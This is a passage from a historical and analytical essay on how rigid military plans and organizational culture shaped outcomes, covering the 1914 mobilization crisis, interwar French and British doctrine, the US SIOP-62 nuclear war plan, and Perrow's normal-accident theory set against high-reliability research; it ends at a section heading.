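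Holmes reads the memorandum as a genuine plan for a war against France alone. He argues that in a two-front war Schlieffen wanted to let the enemy attack first and then strike back, and that Moltke, in notes from 1911, wrongly treated the great sweep as suitable for two fronts. Military History Online's *The Schlieffen Plan and a Two-Front War* quotes a passage from the memorandum that supports Holmes's reading. In it, Schlieffen expected the French to stay on the defensive at first, especially while they could not count on effective Russian help.

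Robert Foley replied to Zuber that Schlieffen kept adapting his ideas to the strategic situation, and that concentrating on France made sense once Japan had crippled the Russian army. Annika Mombauer also objected to the political implications of Zuber's version. Germany prepared and carried out an offensive through neutral Belgium, whatever the status of one memorandum, and she thought Zuber's version risked excusing it.

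Zuber, who is not a neutral party, counts seventeen journal articles in the debate, including four by Holmes, two by Foley and one by Mombauer. A later collection, which StrategyPage's *Book Review* discusses, prints the German deployment plans from 1893 to 1914, so scholars can now argue from the plans themselves. Most still reject Zuber's main conclusion, but his more modest point, that the German army of 1914 did not simply carry out Schlieffen's memorandum, is much more widely accepted.

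Even if Zuber were right about everything, none of this would have helped the Kaiser on 1 August, because nobody in Berlin had a current timetable for the east.

### Knowing what mobilization meant

In *The Guns of August*, Tuchman wrote that the heads of state tried to back away from war in 1914 but that "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Trachtenberg, a historian and political scientist, says this account always appealed to people because it cleared the politicians of blame. His essay opens the debate in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), and much of his case concerns Russia.

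On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on extensive preparations that would let it mobilize faster. It tried to keep them secret, and on 29 July Sazonov assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. A Russian document of November 1912 had already recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army got ready. On 30 July the French advised the Russians to announce that they were slowing their preparations but to continue them. Trachtenberg concludes that ministers who thought these measures were harmless would have taken them openly.

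Sazonov also knew that his army might not be ready. The war minister, Sukhomlinov, sounded confident in official meetings but let him know privately how weak Russia was. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the army's mobilization section, wrote afterwards that war was already decided on 24 July and that the telegrams between the two governments were theatre. Trachtenberg thinks this probably goes too far. He compares the crisis to a poker game in which the Russians raised the stakes, hoping the other side would fold.

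For a few hours it looked as though this might work. Bethmann had supported Austria-Hungary partly because he thought Russia was bluffing. On 29 July he learned that Russia had ordered partial mobilization, and at three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Grey also warned Germany that Britain would probably fight, and promised that Austria-Hungary could get satisfaction from Serbia through mediation. On 31 July he offered to stay out of the war if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal, but the offer came too late because Russia had already ordered general mobilization.

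Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut short talks that might have produced a settlement. But he points out that military preparations had also started the talks, since nobody had taken much interest in a compromise until war seemed likely. A threat that is safe to make is not very convincing, and the steps that persuaded Bethmann that Russia was serious also persuaded the German generals that they had to act.

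Trachtenberg shows convincingly that statesmen accepted a high risk of war, but not that they understood how few choices their staffs had left them. Sazonov knew that mobilizing might mean war, but he did not know that his staff had no plan for a partial mobilization, and British leaders did not know about the attack on Liège.

Two of Trachtenberg's critics in the forum think the military plans mattered even less than he does. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one against Serbia, that France and Russia mobilized only because they could see war coming within days, and that the exact order of the mobilizations is a distraction. Stephen Schuker adds that in France and Russia mostly soldiers thought in terms of preventive war, and that they had little power. Trachtenberg answers such arguments partly by pointing to similar behavior on both sides. A witness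 described beaming faces at the War Ministry in Berlin on 31 July, but there was also "unconcealed joy" at French headquarters the day before. Officers on both sides were apparently pleased, which weakens Lieber's use of the Berlin celebrations as evidence.

Another objection is that earlier crises did not lead to a war between great powers. In *Why 1914 but Not Before?*, Levy and Mulligan (2021) list those of 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13, and argue that slowly changing causes cannot explain why 1914 was different. Europe's armies had offensive plans in several of these crises, which rules out any simple claim that such plans lead to war. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that plans limited the choices in 1914, because Germany still had a plan for fighting Russia first during most of the earlier crises but no longer had one in July 1914.

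### What two to four days were worth

Trachtenberg uses the secrecy of the Russian preparations to show that ministers knew the risks. The secrecy also supports Van Evera's argument, because a government that hides its preparations must think a head start is worth having. Van Evera uses "preemptive" broadly, to cover an attack meant to forestall an attack, a mobilization meant to forestall a mobilization, as in Russia, and an attack meant to forestall defensive preparations, as at Liège. Snyder's finding that no general staff expected to win the war with a two-day lead therefore answers only part of Van Evera's argument.

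Van Evera estimates that a government could gain about two to four days by moving first. Events in July roughly fit this estimate. Russian preparations began on the night of 25 July, and by 28 July Moltke was warning that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. Trachtenberg cites research by the historian Ulrich Trumpener showing that German army intelligence had a good picture of what the Russians were doing. The Russians therefore kept their secret for perhaps three days.

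Suppose two equal armies each need fifteen days to mobilize, their men arrive at a steady rate, and one army starts three days early. When the slower army has been mobilizing for six days, it has 40 percent of its men in place and its rival has 60 percent, so it is outnumbered three to two. After twelve days it has 80 percent and its rival has 100 percent, so it is outnumbered five to four. Three days later the two are equal again. The early starter has a useful advantage for about two weeks, but only if it can attack before all its own men have arrived and the defence is weak enough for a three-to-two lead to matter.

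The actual armies were not so evenly matched. By the Russian staff's 1913 estimates, a secret head start of three days would have let Russia finish mobilizing at about the same time as Germany, or a little before. That was hardly enough to conquer Prussia. It was alarming in Berlin mainly because Moltke had about forty days to defeat France before he had to face the Russians, and each day Russia gained left him one day fewer. A German army that planned to hold both frontiers could have lost three days without much harm. The value of moving first thus depended heavily on what the staffs had decided years earlier to do with their armies.

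Richard Ned Lebow, in *What can International Relations Theory learn from the origins of World War I?* (2014), finds that leaders tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves. This supports Trachtenberg, because leaders who felt trapped may still have had a choice. But it also supports Van Evera, whose theory is largely about beliefs that were stronger than the facts justified.

Scholars built much of this theory from the July 1914 crisis. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, warn that testing a theory on a case that helped shape it is a serious problem. Van Evera's account of 1914 may be correct, but the crisis cannot confirm it the way an independent case could.

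### Sensible aims and rigid plans

A government can have good reasons for wanting to attack and still end up with a plan that nobody can change. Sagan's own account of Germany describes something like this. The attack in the west depended on assumptions about Liège and Britain. He acknowledges that both had begun to fail by the end of July, when the British had made their position clear and the Belgians were preparing to defend Liège, but that the politicians could no longer draw back. His argument gives strong reason to doubt that organizational interest was the main cause of the French and Russian offensives, but it doesn't explain why the German staff had no other plan ready when its assumptions failed.

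Lieber's evidence makes ignorance a poor explanation for the German plan, but it is consistent with self-interest. Förster, the historian who supplied much of that evidence, argued in a passage that The Strategy Bridge quotes that the General Staff "simply could not afford to accept" that war was no longer a usable policy. If it had, he argued, the staff and the whole army would have lost their high standing in German society. This inference about motives is hard to prove, but it is much the same explanation that Snyder would give.

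Trachtenberg's argument is the most damaging to any claim that the plans caused the war by themselves, since ministers in St Petersburg and Berlin took risks they could have refused. The organizational explanation can account only for which options they had. Germany's were the worst, because the planned attack on Liège meant that Bethmann could not answer Russia's general mobilization with a German one and keep negotiating.

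## Military culture and civilian control as rival explanations

Bethmann could not keep negotiating while mobilizing in 1914, partly because German politicians had left operations to the soldiers. An obvious remedy is for politicians to supervise war plans closely. The years between the world wars are a better test of this remedy than the July crisis, because few continental politicians had tried it by 1914. The armed forces of Britain, France and Germany still wanted money, prestige and independence between the wars, but they prepared for war very differently, and politicians interfered with them for very different reasons.

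### Three countries between the wars

Posen compared the three countries' doctrines on whether they were offensive, defensive or deterrent, how well they fitted the government's political aims, and how innovative they were. Organization theory predicts that armed forces left to themselves will choose offensive doctrines, pay little attention to diplomacy and change slowly. Balance-of-power theory predicts that doctrines will differ with each country's position. A state that seeks conquest needs an offensive doctrine, while one that is content with its borders and hopes for allies can adopt a defensive one.

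Balance-of-power theory also predicts when politicians will intervene in military planning. In quiet years they have other things to do, so the soldiers get their way. As a foreign threat grows, politicians start asking what the armed forces plan to do, and they force changes if the plans are alarming.

Britain fits this prediction best. The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted to win wars by bombing the enemy's homeland, a mission that also justified its existence as a separate service. German rearmament frightened ministers, and in December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, persuaded the cabinet to put fighters ahead of bombers. In 1940 those fighters, directed by radar, held off the German air force. Left alone, the RAF would probably have bought more bombers. But Inskip chose between programmes that airmen had already prepared, which is about as much influence as Allison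 would expect a minister to have. British airmen had organized an air defence of London during the First World War, and an air marshal, Hugh Dowding, championed radar and fighters in the 1930s.

Germany is a weaker test because both theories predict that it would plan to attack. The case can distinguish between them only on innovation. Hitler wanted short wars against one opponent at a time, and he backed the officers who believed in massed tanks over more cautious generals. But the army had been training for mobile warfare since the 1920s, well before he could have ordered it to.

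The French army planned to defend, although organization theory predicts that armies will prefer to attack. Posen argued that France was weaker than Germany and needed Britain to share the burden of a war, so it avoided a doctrine that Britain might see as aggressive. He also argued that a defensive doctrine reduced uncertainty for the French army. That may well be true, but it weakens his general theory, because if prepared positions can make a war as predictable as an attack can, the wish for predictability gives armies no reason to prefer attack.

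### What French officers believed about conscripts

Elizabeth Kier offers a different explanation of the French case in a chapter of *The Culture of National Security* (Katzenstein 1996). She objects first to Posen's chronology. In the 1920s, French war plans called for an invasion that would cut Germany in two. They became plainly defensive in 1929, about four years before Hitler took power and six before Germany brought back conscription.

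She also finds no evidence that French leaders chose their doctrine to please Britain. They occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923 despite British displeasure. They also designed their war plans to draw the Germans into Belgium so that Britain would feel threatened. When an officer remarked in December 1927 that France could help itself only with allies, the defence minister called the remark useless and dangerous.

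Weakness can be a sensible reason for either an offensive or a defensive doctrine. In the early 1920s an official French report argued that a country with fewer people and less industry than Germany had to attack, because it would lose a long war. Ten years later French leaders argued that the same weakness obliged them to defend and wait for allies. Posen's defenders could reply that France's situation abroad changed in an important way in 1929, when it agreed to withdraw its troops from the Rhineland and so gave up its best starting point for an invasion. Kier answers that the army itself repeatedly blamed the change in doctrine on shorter military service and did not mention German power.

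Her own theory starts with politicians, who in her view think about who controls armed force at home before they think about foreign enemies. The French Left feared that long-serving soldiers would obey their officers against the republic. The Right wanted soldiers who would obey their officers if workers revolted. The two sides hardly disagreed about training. Horace de Choiseul, arguing for longer service, conceded that a man could use his weapons after one year but complained that he had not learned to obey. A coalition of the Left and centre won the 1924 election and cut service to one year in 1928.

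These positions did not follow automatically from being on the left or the right. The British Left saw conscription as a tool of empire, and American trade unionists distrusted the militia because state governments used it to break strikes.

French generals opposed the cut and lost. Without a professional army, they gave up on attacking, because they were convinced that short-service conscripts could only defend. This conviction was part of what Kier calls the army's organizational culture, the assumptions, values and knowledge through which its members understand their work. General Eugène Debeney thought short-service conscripts fit only for the second line, and General Maxime Weygand doubted that a militia could handle modern equipment. Philippe Pétain, the best-known defender of Verdun, called a professional army "above all an offensive instrument".

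Nothing else forced them to do so. The army had money, and it knew about mechanized warfare from its own journals and from Germany. Politicians had not asked for a defensive doctrine. Even the Maginot Line, the chain of forts along the German border, was compatible with attack. Several generals wanted forts mainly so that fewer troops could hold the frontier while the rest invaded Germany. Foch warned that building a "Wall of China" would lead to defeat. Officers argued about this for most of the 1920s, so the slaughter of the First World War cannot have settled the matter by itself.

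The French doctrine, which officers called the methodical battle, was extremely rigid. Every unit was to move on a strict timetable under central control, with as little improvisation as possible. A German officer described French tactics as an attempt to provide for every eventuality "in the smallest detail". An army can evidently plan a defence as inflexibly as Moltke's staff planned an attack. French civilians had helped bring about this rigidity, although they were trying to protect the republic from its own soldiers and had given little thought to tactics.

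Charles de Gaulle, then a middle-ranking officer, tried to change the doctrine in the 1930s. He proposed adding a force of 100,000 professionals, each serving six years, to attack with armoured divisions. The high command objected that this would split the army in two, since the conscripts would lose their best officers. The Left feared that the leader of such a force would march on Paris. De Gaulle never proposed to attack with conscripts, although that would have removed the political objection. In 1936 he turned to a politician, Paul Reynaud, for support, which scandalized his fellow officers, and the next year the high command took him off the promotion list.

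### Conviction or convenience

Kier and the organizational theorists disagree about where an army's preferences come from. The theorists derive them from the army's interests, which implies that two armies in the same position should want much the same doctrine. Kier thinks the preferences depend on culture, so predicting what an army will want requires knowing what its officers believe. Cultural explanations can easily become circular, though, because a historian can always infer a belief from what an army did and then use the belief to explain the same action. Kier tries to avoid this by looking for the beliefs in training manuals, academy courses, private papers and military journals.

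Officers might also have claimed to despise conscripts only to help them in the argument over service. Her best reply is that their low opinion of such troops led them to misjudge the German army in 1914, which a mere pretence would not have done. French intelligence reported that the Germans would put young troops and reservists in their front line, but the French command dismissed the reports because it could not imagine such troops attacking. It underestimated the German offensive by twenty corps, or at least 680,000 men.

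The peace negotiations after the war provide further evidence. Britain and France both wanted a weak Germany, but they reached opposite conclusions about which kind of army would keep it weak. The French proposed leaving it a conscript army, because they feared a smaller force of experienced professionals more. Prime Minister David Lloyd George feared that conscription would give Germany two million trained men in ten years, so he insisted on a small professional army.

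Kier also found armed forces asking for less money than their governments were willing to spend. In 1936 General Maurice Gamelin requested nine billion francs, and a left-wing government gave him fourteen. The British Foreign Office complained that the RAF's requests were too modest. The British army chose a defensive doctrine even though it was short of money, had led the world in experiments with tanks, and was free to write its own doctrine. This evidence is hard to reconcile with Van Evera's view that services always ask for more, although his figures come from the United States after 1945, when money was much easier to get.

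Kier's case also has weaknesses. She writes that the defensive doctrine was partly one element of a package that let the French army keep a small, fairly autonomous professional core. That is an organizational interest, so her explanation does not entirely replace the one she criticizes. Her theory also has trouble explaining what happened after France raised service to two years in 1935. Weygand had complained in 1932 that the army changed profoundly when service fell below two years, so on her theory restoring two-year service should have revived interest in attack, but it did not. Kier could answer that most reservists had served only one year and that the army had already written its manuals and built its forts. But that answer means that existing routines and fortifications, rather than culture, explain a good deal of what happened after 1935.

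Geography and experience may explain some of the rest. History of War's *The Seeds of Disaster*, a review of Robert Doughty's history of French doctrine, notes that much of French industry lay dangerously close to the eastern border, which is an obvious reason to hold that border from the first day of a war. The French also expected another war to resemble the later stages of the last one.

Critics have also questioned how much the doctrine mattered in 1940. Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, argues that France and Britain failed because they carried out their doctrines badly, not because of the doctrines themselves. On the evening of 13 May 1940, after German infantry had crossed the river Meuse near Sedan, French commanders began preparing a counter-attack with tanks. It started the next morning, when German tanks were crossing too. A doctrine that required careful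 preparation would explain the delay, but so would poor communications and frightened troops. The defeat is therefore weak evidence about the doctrine. Kier's explanation of why the army adopted it does not depend on how the campaign went.

The most likely explanation combines interest and belief. Before 1914, French officers were defending long service, which gave them good reason to claim that only long-serving troops could attack. By 1928 they had lost the debate over long service, and the claim now implied that their own army could not attack. They still believed it, because a claim that had begun partly as a convenience was now part of what officers learned at the academy.

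### Habits of destruction in the German army

In *Absolute Destruction*, Hull (2005) also explains an army's behavior by its culture, but she focuses more on habits than on doctrine. She argues that the German army's routines and practices, which no effective civilian institution checked, led it increasingly to seek the complete destruction of its enemies. In a review of the book, Fritz describes military culture in this sense as deeply ingrained routines, ways of thinking and practices in war. Officers can act on such habits without defending them or even noticing them.

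Hull begins in German South West Africa, now Namibia, where the Herero people rebelled in 1904. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted to negotiate. Berlin gave control of the campaign to the General Staff, still under Schlieffen, and sent General Lothar von Trotha. In August Trotha tried to surround the Herero at the Waterberg plateau and destroy them in a single battle, but they broke out and fled towards the desert. He pursued them and cut them off from water. In October he ordered his troops to shoot Herero men and drive the women and children away, and tens of thousands of people died.

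The army's interests don't explain this well. The campaign was expensive and brought little glory, and the colony lost most of its labour force. A negotiated surrender would have cost the army less and let it claim a victory. In Hull's account, officers had learned to see total victory in battle as the only real success. When they failed to get it, they used more force, because they had no practised way to settle for less.

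She traces this pattern through to 1918. In January 1917 the navy promised that unrestricted submarine warfare would make Britain give in within about five months. Bethmann doubted it but gave way, and the United States entered the war. In October 1918, after the government had asked for an armistice, the admirals planned one last battle against the British fleet, and their sailors mutinied. The war planners of 1914 show a milder form of the same habit. A staff that thinks only a crushing victory counts is unlikely to prepare a limited campaign that a chancellor could use in a limited crisis.

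Kleen (2016), in *Absolute Destruction a Problematic and Contradictory Book*, objects that Hull starts from her thesis and forces the evidence to fit it. Extreme episodes do make a military culture look more uniform than it was, and Leutwein was himself an army officer. Other armies also caused mass death among civilians in colonial wars, so atrocities alone do not prove German habits were unusual.

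A comparison with Britain supports Hull's argument about outside checks. During the Boer War the British army held families in camps where tens of thousands died, mostly of disease. The campaigner Emily Hobhouse published what she had seen there, and the government sent a committee of women to investigate. Civilian officials took over the camps, and the death rate fell sharply. The German government also intervened, but with less effect. Chancellor Bülow got the Kaiser to withdraw Trotha's order in December 1904, but the army then put the surviving Herero in camps, where thousands more died.

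### What civilian control changed

Bülow's intervention changed the order but left the army's way of working much as it was. His limited success is unsurprising, because the Kaiser commanded the German army and Bülow, as chancellor, could only try to persuade him. The French law of 1928 replaced an offensive doctrine with a defensive one that was at least as rigid. In Britain, Inskip's intervention gave the country a defence it badly needed. Politicians in both countries had formal authority over their armed forces, so authority alone cannot explain why their interventions turned out so differently.

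The politicians' goals seem to matter more. Inskip wanted to know how Britain would survive a German air attack, and he had airmen who could offer a different answer from the bomber enthusiasts. French deputies wanted to know whether soldiers might overthrow the republic, and they got a reasonable answer, but it had little to do with stopping German tanks. Posen is probably right that a growing threat makes politicians look harder at military plans, but he is too optimistic in assuming that they will look mainly at the foreign threat, especially in a country whose parties fear one another.

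Civilian control is also hard to measure. *Civilian Control of the Military* points out that few issues clearly set civilians against officers, because each side is often divided. Other officers and politicians opposed de Gaulle, an officer, and Reynaud, a politician, so it would be misleading to count that dispute as a victory for either civilian or military control.

The American army is a useful case because its obedience to civilians was never seriously in doubt. Miller finds Kier's theory persuasive for interwar France but thinks it fails for the United States, where both parties held similar views of the military. But his evidence fits her theory better than he allows. Kier expects politicians who agree about the army's place at home to pay more attention to foreign threats, and Miller found that such threats explain much of the change in American doctrine.

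Miller followed that doctrine through successive editions of Field Manual 100-5, the army's main statement of how it fights. Over the century the doctrine had to cover nuclear war, counter-insurgency and peacekeeping as well as conventional battle. By the later Cold War the army could not keep up with these growing duties, and Miller thinks this is why it began to use doctrine as a shield. Civilian control had made the army obedient without making its doctrine follow the government's policy.

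## Rigid plans and accidents in United States nuclear command

The American case challenges the idea that strong civilian control prevents rigid war plans. Few civilian leaders have been better placed to control their generals' plans than Dwight Eisenhower. He had commanded the Allied armies in western Europe before he became president, and no American officer disputed his right to give orders. He still left office in January 1961 with a nuclear war plan that, by his own account, had frightened the devil out of him.

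The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, combined bombers, land-based missiles and submarines in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr 2004) quotes the historian David Rosenberg, who admired the plan as a technical triumph but also called it "an American Schlieffen Plan", with even less basis in political and military reality than the German one.

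### How the plan became a single attack

In the late 1950s the American nuclear stockpile grew quickly, and commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific received their own nuclear weapons. By March 1960 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range nuclear force, was due to strike only about half of the scheduled targets. Different commanders often planned to hit the same target, and their aircraft could interfere with one another. Conferences failed to solve these problems. They were a good reason to adopt a common plan, but that plan could still have included several smaller attacks for a president to choose from.

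In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, an Air Force officer who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), proposed a national target list and a single plan, prepared "for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible". He wanted commanders to depend as little as possible on communications once the attack had begun, presumably because Soviet bombs might cut them. This worry alone favoured a fixed plan, because a commander who might never receive a second message would need complete instructions in the first.

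The services then fought over who would write the plan. The Air Force wanted SAC to write it. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, wanted the Joint Chiefs to keep direct control and the regional commanders to carry out their own strikes, because he thought this would be more flexible. He also suspected the Air Force of trying to take over the Navy's new Polaris missile submarines and complained that its leaders used "exactly the same techniques as the Communists". Twining told Eisenhower that the Navy would sabotage any trial of the new arrangement.

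Eisenhower heard Burke out in a two-hour meeting on 11 August 1960 and backed his defense secretary, Thomas Gates. Gates gave the work to a new joint staff at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, under SAC's commander, General Thomas Power. Officers from every service joined it, but most came from SAC. SAC's powerful computers had apparently influenced Gates's decision, but in October a Navy investigation concluded that SAC used computers for less than 5 percent of its targeting work.

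Eisenhower knowingly supported SAC's single attack. In the August meeting he insisted on a completely integrated plan with a simultaneous first strike, though he objected to its size. In November 1958 he had been appalled by a study that assigned a weapon to every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, and he had asked for a comparison of three target lists: military sites, cities and industry, and a mixture of both. The study group concluded that the United States could "prevail" only by attacking the mixture. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, noted in his diary that prevailing in this sense meant killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. Eisenhower still approved the mixture in February 1960.

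Power's staff had only a few months. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President John F. Kennedy, planners cut a list of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations, which they grouped around 1,060 aiming points.

Planners then had to get the weapons to their targets without destroying their own aircraft. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, describes the "strike timing sheets" that set out how and when each bomber or missile would reach its target, and suggests that the plan consisted essentially of these sheets. The first weapons would destroy air defences at the edge of Soviet territory to open corridors for the bombers behind them. Removing an early target might therefore expose a later bomber to guns and fighters that the plan assumed were gone, so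 one change required many others, as it had with the trains of 1914.

### The price of near certainty

The plan was so large mainly because of how sure the planners wanted to be of destroying each target. Suppose each weapon has a chance *p* of arriving, any weapon that arrives destroys the target, and the weapons succeed or fail independently. If planners assign *n* weapons, the chance that at least one arrives is

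1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 75 percent, a planner needs one weapon for 70 percent assurance, two for 90 percent, three for 97 percent and four for 99 percent. In February 1961, Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force, and that raising it to 99 percent would double it.

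The official policy set a minimum of 75 percent assurance of delivery at each target. The average in the finished plan was 85 percent, and Burke complained that planners wanted 97 percent for 202 aiming points. Weapons added to raise the assurance would add to the destruction even if the first one worked. Of four weapons with a 75 percent chance each, three would arrive on average. Planners did not count the damage from weapons that missed, although Burke pointed out that "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". When McNamara asked how many weapons the criteria would assign to a city like Nagasaki, which a single bomb of about 22 kilotons had destroyed in 1945, the staff answered three of 80 kilotons each.

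Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff in its first years, later said that overkill had built up SAC's prestige and created the need for more forces and a larger budget. He was a Navy officer describing a rival, but Rosenberg's 1983 article *The Origins of Overkill* partly supports him. In Rosenberg's account, SAC grew more independent during the 1950s, and intelligence estimates kept adding targets, which justified more weapons. Eisenhower came to suspect that the plan was "an engine generating escalating force requirements". General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, complained that the planners had started from the weapons they had instead of from what the attack was meant to achieve. Under that method, every new bomber adds to the planned destruction without anyone having to decide how much is enough.

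All this fits the argument that armed forces seek budgets and autonomy, but the Navy's objections served its own interests just as much. Polaris missiles were accurate enough to hit cities but not hardened military sites, so a smaller plan aimed at deterrence would have given submarines a larger share of the work. Kistiakowsky's opinion is more useful because he had no service to defend. When he inspected the plan in November 1960, he largely agreed with the admirals that it would cause excessive damage. He also thought it was the best that could be expected in the circumstances and recommended putting it into effect.

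### Why the planners left out fire

A nuclear explosion starts fires over a wide area, and these can merge into a single mass fire that burns a whole city. SIOP-62's planners counted only blast damage. Burke and Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, objected. One of Burke's staff asked whether fires would get worse after the attack destroyed the pumping stations that supplied water for firefighting. Senior officers raised the omission before and after the plan's approval, so it can't have been due to simple ignorance.

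Lynn Eden, a sociologist at Stanford, argues in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that planners left out fire damage because of the way organizations build up knowledge. During the Second World War, American air planners mostly aimed to destroy particular factories with high explosive, so they studied what blast did to buildings. After the war their successors hired structural engineers and used nuclear test results to work out how much pressure would wreck each type of structure. Fire specialists had little part in this work, and most research on fire went to civil defence. By 1960 a target planner could look up a number for blast but had no comparable number for fire. Planners concluded that fire was too unpredictable to count, although blast was easier to predict in large part because their organization had put more effort into predicting it.

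Eden's explanation accounts for how the omission began better than the obvious alternative, that SAC ignored fire because doing so made each target need more weapons. The habit predated SAC, and it made each weapon look less destructive, which is an odd choice for a service that wanted to advertise its power. Self-interest may still help explain why SAC was slow to correct the omission when the admirals complained, since a correction would have implied that SAC had more weapons than it needed.

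The omission affected what presidents knew as well as how many bombs the Air Force bought. In Burke's papers, the journalist Fred Kaplan found estimates that a full attack would kill 285 million people. Burr, citing Eden, warns that such estimates were seriously low because the planners had left out mass fires.

### What Kennedy heard about withholding part of the attack

During the crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union over Berlin in the summer of 1961, Kennedy might have had to use SIOP-62, the war plan his predecessor had left him. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum of 5 September by the White House aide Carl Kaysen, warned that the two concepts behind the plan might well be inappropriate to the situation. About a week later General Lyman Lemnitzer, Twining's successor, briefed the president on the plan. Sagan got most of the briefing's text declassified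 and published it in 1987.

On paper, Kennedy had fourteen options, which differed in how long the forces had to prepare. Under Option 1, the forces on alert would launch, with 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. Under Option 14, they had at least fourteen hours to prepare, and everything would launch, with 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons. A president who wanted a smaller war, rather than a less prepared one, had to hold back strikes.

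Lemnitzer told Kennedy that he could spare the Soviet satellite countries, apart from their air defences, and could even order that no weapon be aimed directly at a city. He advised against doing either. He said that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that leaving out any category of target would involve "grave risks". Nobody could quickly rework the plan for different conditions once the order had gone out, and weapons held back might not survive for later use. The Soviets might not notice that the attack was limited, because about 800 of the roughly 1,000 aiming points were military and many of these were close to cities. Fallout would kill many millions in any case. Too many options might also cause confusion under attack.

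Some of these reasons were physical constraints, like Moltke's trains, but others followed from the planners' own choices. For example, they had assumed that weapons would burst on the ground, which produces far more fallout than an air burst, and they used weapons that averaged 3.8 megatons. Lemnitzer could then cite fallout as a reason that sparing the cities would not help much. The German staff had reasoned similarly in 1912, when it counted Belgian resistance against its eastern plan even though its western plan would provoke that resistance.

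The argument from confusion is better. SAC's own historians later pointed out that a selective attack needs central control, which a Soviet strike would probably have crippled because communications were so vulnerable. That is a strong case for a simple plan after a surprise attack, but a weak one for having no alternative when the United States struck first. SIOP-62 also covered that situation, with an option to attack on warning that the Soviets were about to do so. With fourteen hours or more to prepare and communications intact, a president could surely have handled more than one choice.

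The previous winter, General David Shoup, who commanded the Marine Corps, had asked Power whether the United States could leave China out of an attack if the Chinese weren't fighting. Power reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of it, "because it would really screw up the plan". Kaplan learned of the exchange from interviews he conducted years afterwards, so the wording may have changed in retelling, but Shoup put the same objection in writing in February 1961. Kennedy was not satisfied either. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, Lemnitzer received a list of questions on 19 September that included whether attacks could exclude urban areas.

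### Perrow's two dimensions

Lemnitzer's briefing assumed that warnings would be genuine and that forces would do only what they were ordered to do. If either assumption is wrong, a plan with one enormous response becomes much more dangerous. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve there stuck open, but an indicator in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed.

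Perrow classified technologies by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. In most factories, parts affect one another in the order of production, so an operator can see where a fault will lead. In a complex system, a component can also interact with others "outside the normal production sequence", according to Perrow's definition as quoted in *When Accidents Are Normal*. For example, a leak may drip on a cable that serves an alarm on a different machine. A tightly coupled system has, in Perrow's words, "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so when one step goes wrong, the next follows before anybody can intervene.

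Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. A university is complex because its departments affect one another in unexpected ways, but it is loosely coupled, so problems can wait until next term. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can work out in advance what to do if something goes wrong. Perrow thought that a system with both properties would eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators were. He called this a normal accident because it follows from the system's design, although it may be very rare. He counted nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons among these systems.

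Safeguards do not necessarily help. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that extra warnings and safety devices add complexity and so can create new kinds of accident. The 1986 meltdown at Chernobyl, for example, began during a test of a safety system.

This can happen with an alarm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a sensor misses one attack in a hundred. Two such sensors will both miss an attack only once in ten thousand times if they fail independently. But if they share a power supply that fails once in a thousand times, the chance of missing an attack rises to about eleven in ten thousand, eleven times what the designer expected. The second sensor also adds false alarms. If each sensor gives a false alarm on one night in a hundred, and either can trigger an alert, there will be false alerts on about two nights in a hundred. Requiring both sensors to agree would prevent most of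 these, but then a single faulty sensor could hide a real attack.

Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. People running a complex system need freedom to investigate, because only they are close enough to notice when something strange is happening, and this favours decentralized authority. A tightly coupled system leaves no time to investigate, so operators must carry out prepared responses exactly and at once, which favours central control and strict drill. An organization that runs a system with both properties can't fully do either. This problem was acute for American nuclear commanders. They wanted nobody below the president to start a war, but they also wanted to retaliate if a Soviet attack killed him, so some field commanders had advance authority to launch.

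### Organizations that seemed to avoid accidents

In the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley noticed that some dangerous organizations had far fewer accidents than this theory led them to expect. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group began with her, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. They studied air traffic control, flight operations on the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and a California electricity grid that included a nuclear power station. La Porte and Consolini (1991) titled their paper on the puzzle *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*.

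Their work became known as high-reliability theory. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions that the theory's supporters consider important. Leaders must put safety first and tell everyone so. The organization needs backup channels, constant training, and a culture that new members absorb. People close to a problem need the authority to act on it, and everyone must learn from accidents, near misses, and simulations.

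The carrier crews offered an answer to Perrow's dilemma about management by being centralized and decentralized at different moments. In normal operations they followed a strict hierarchy, but when something went wrong on the flight deck, even a junior sailor could stop the landings. This worked partly because everybody had practised it hundreds of times and shared the same idea of danger. It is harder to see how nuclear commanders could get the same practice, because nobody has ever fought the war that SIOP-62 was written for.

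### Sagan's test

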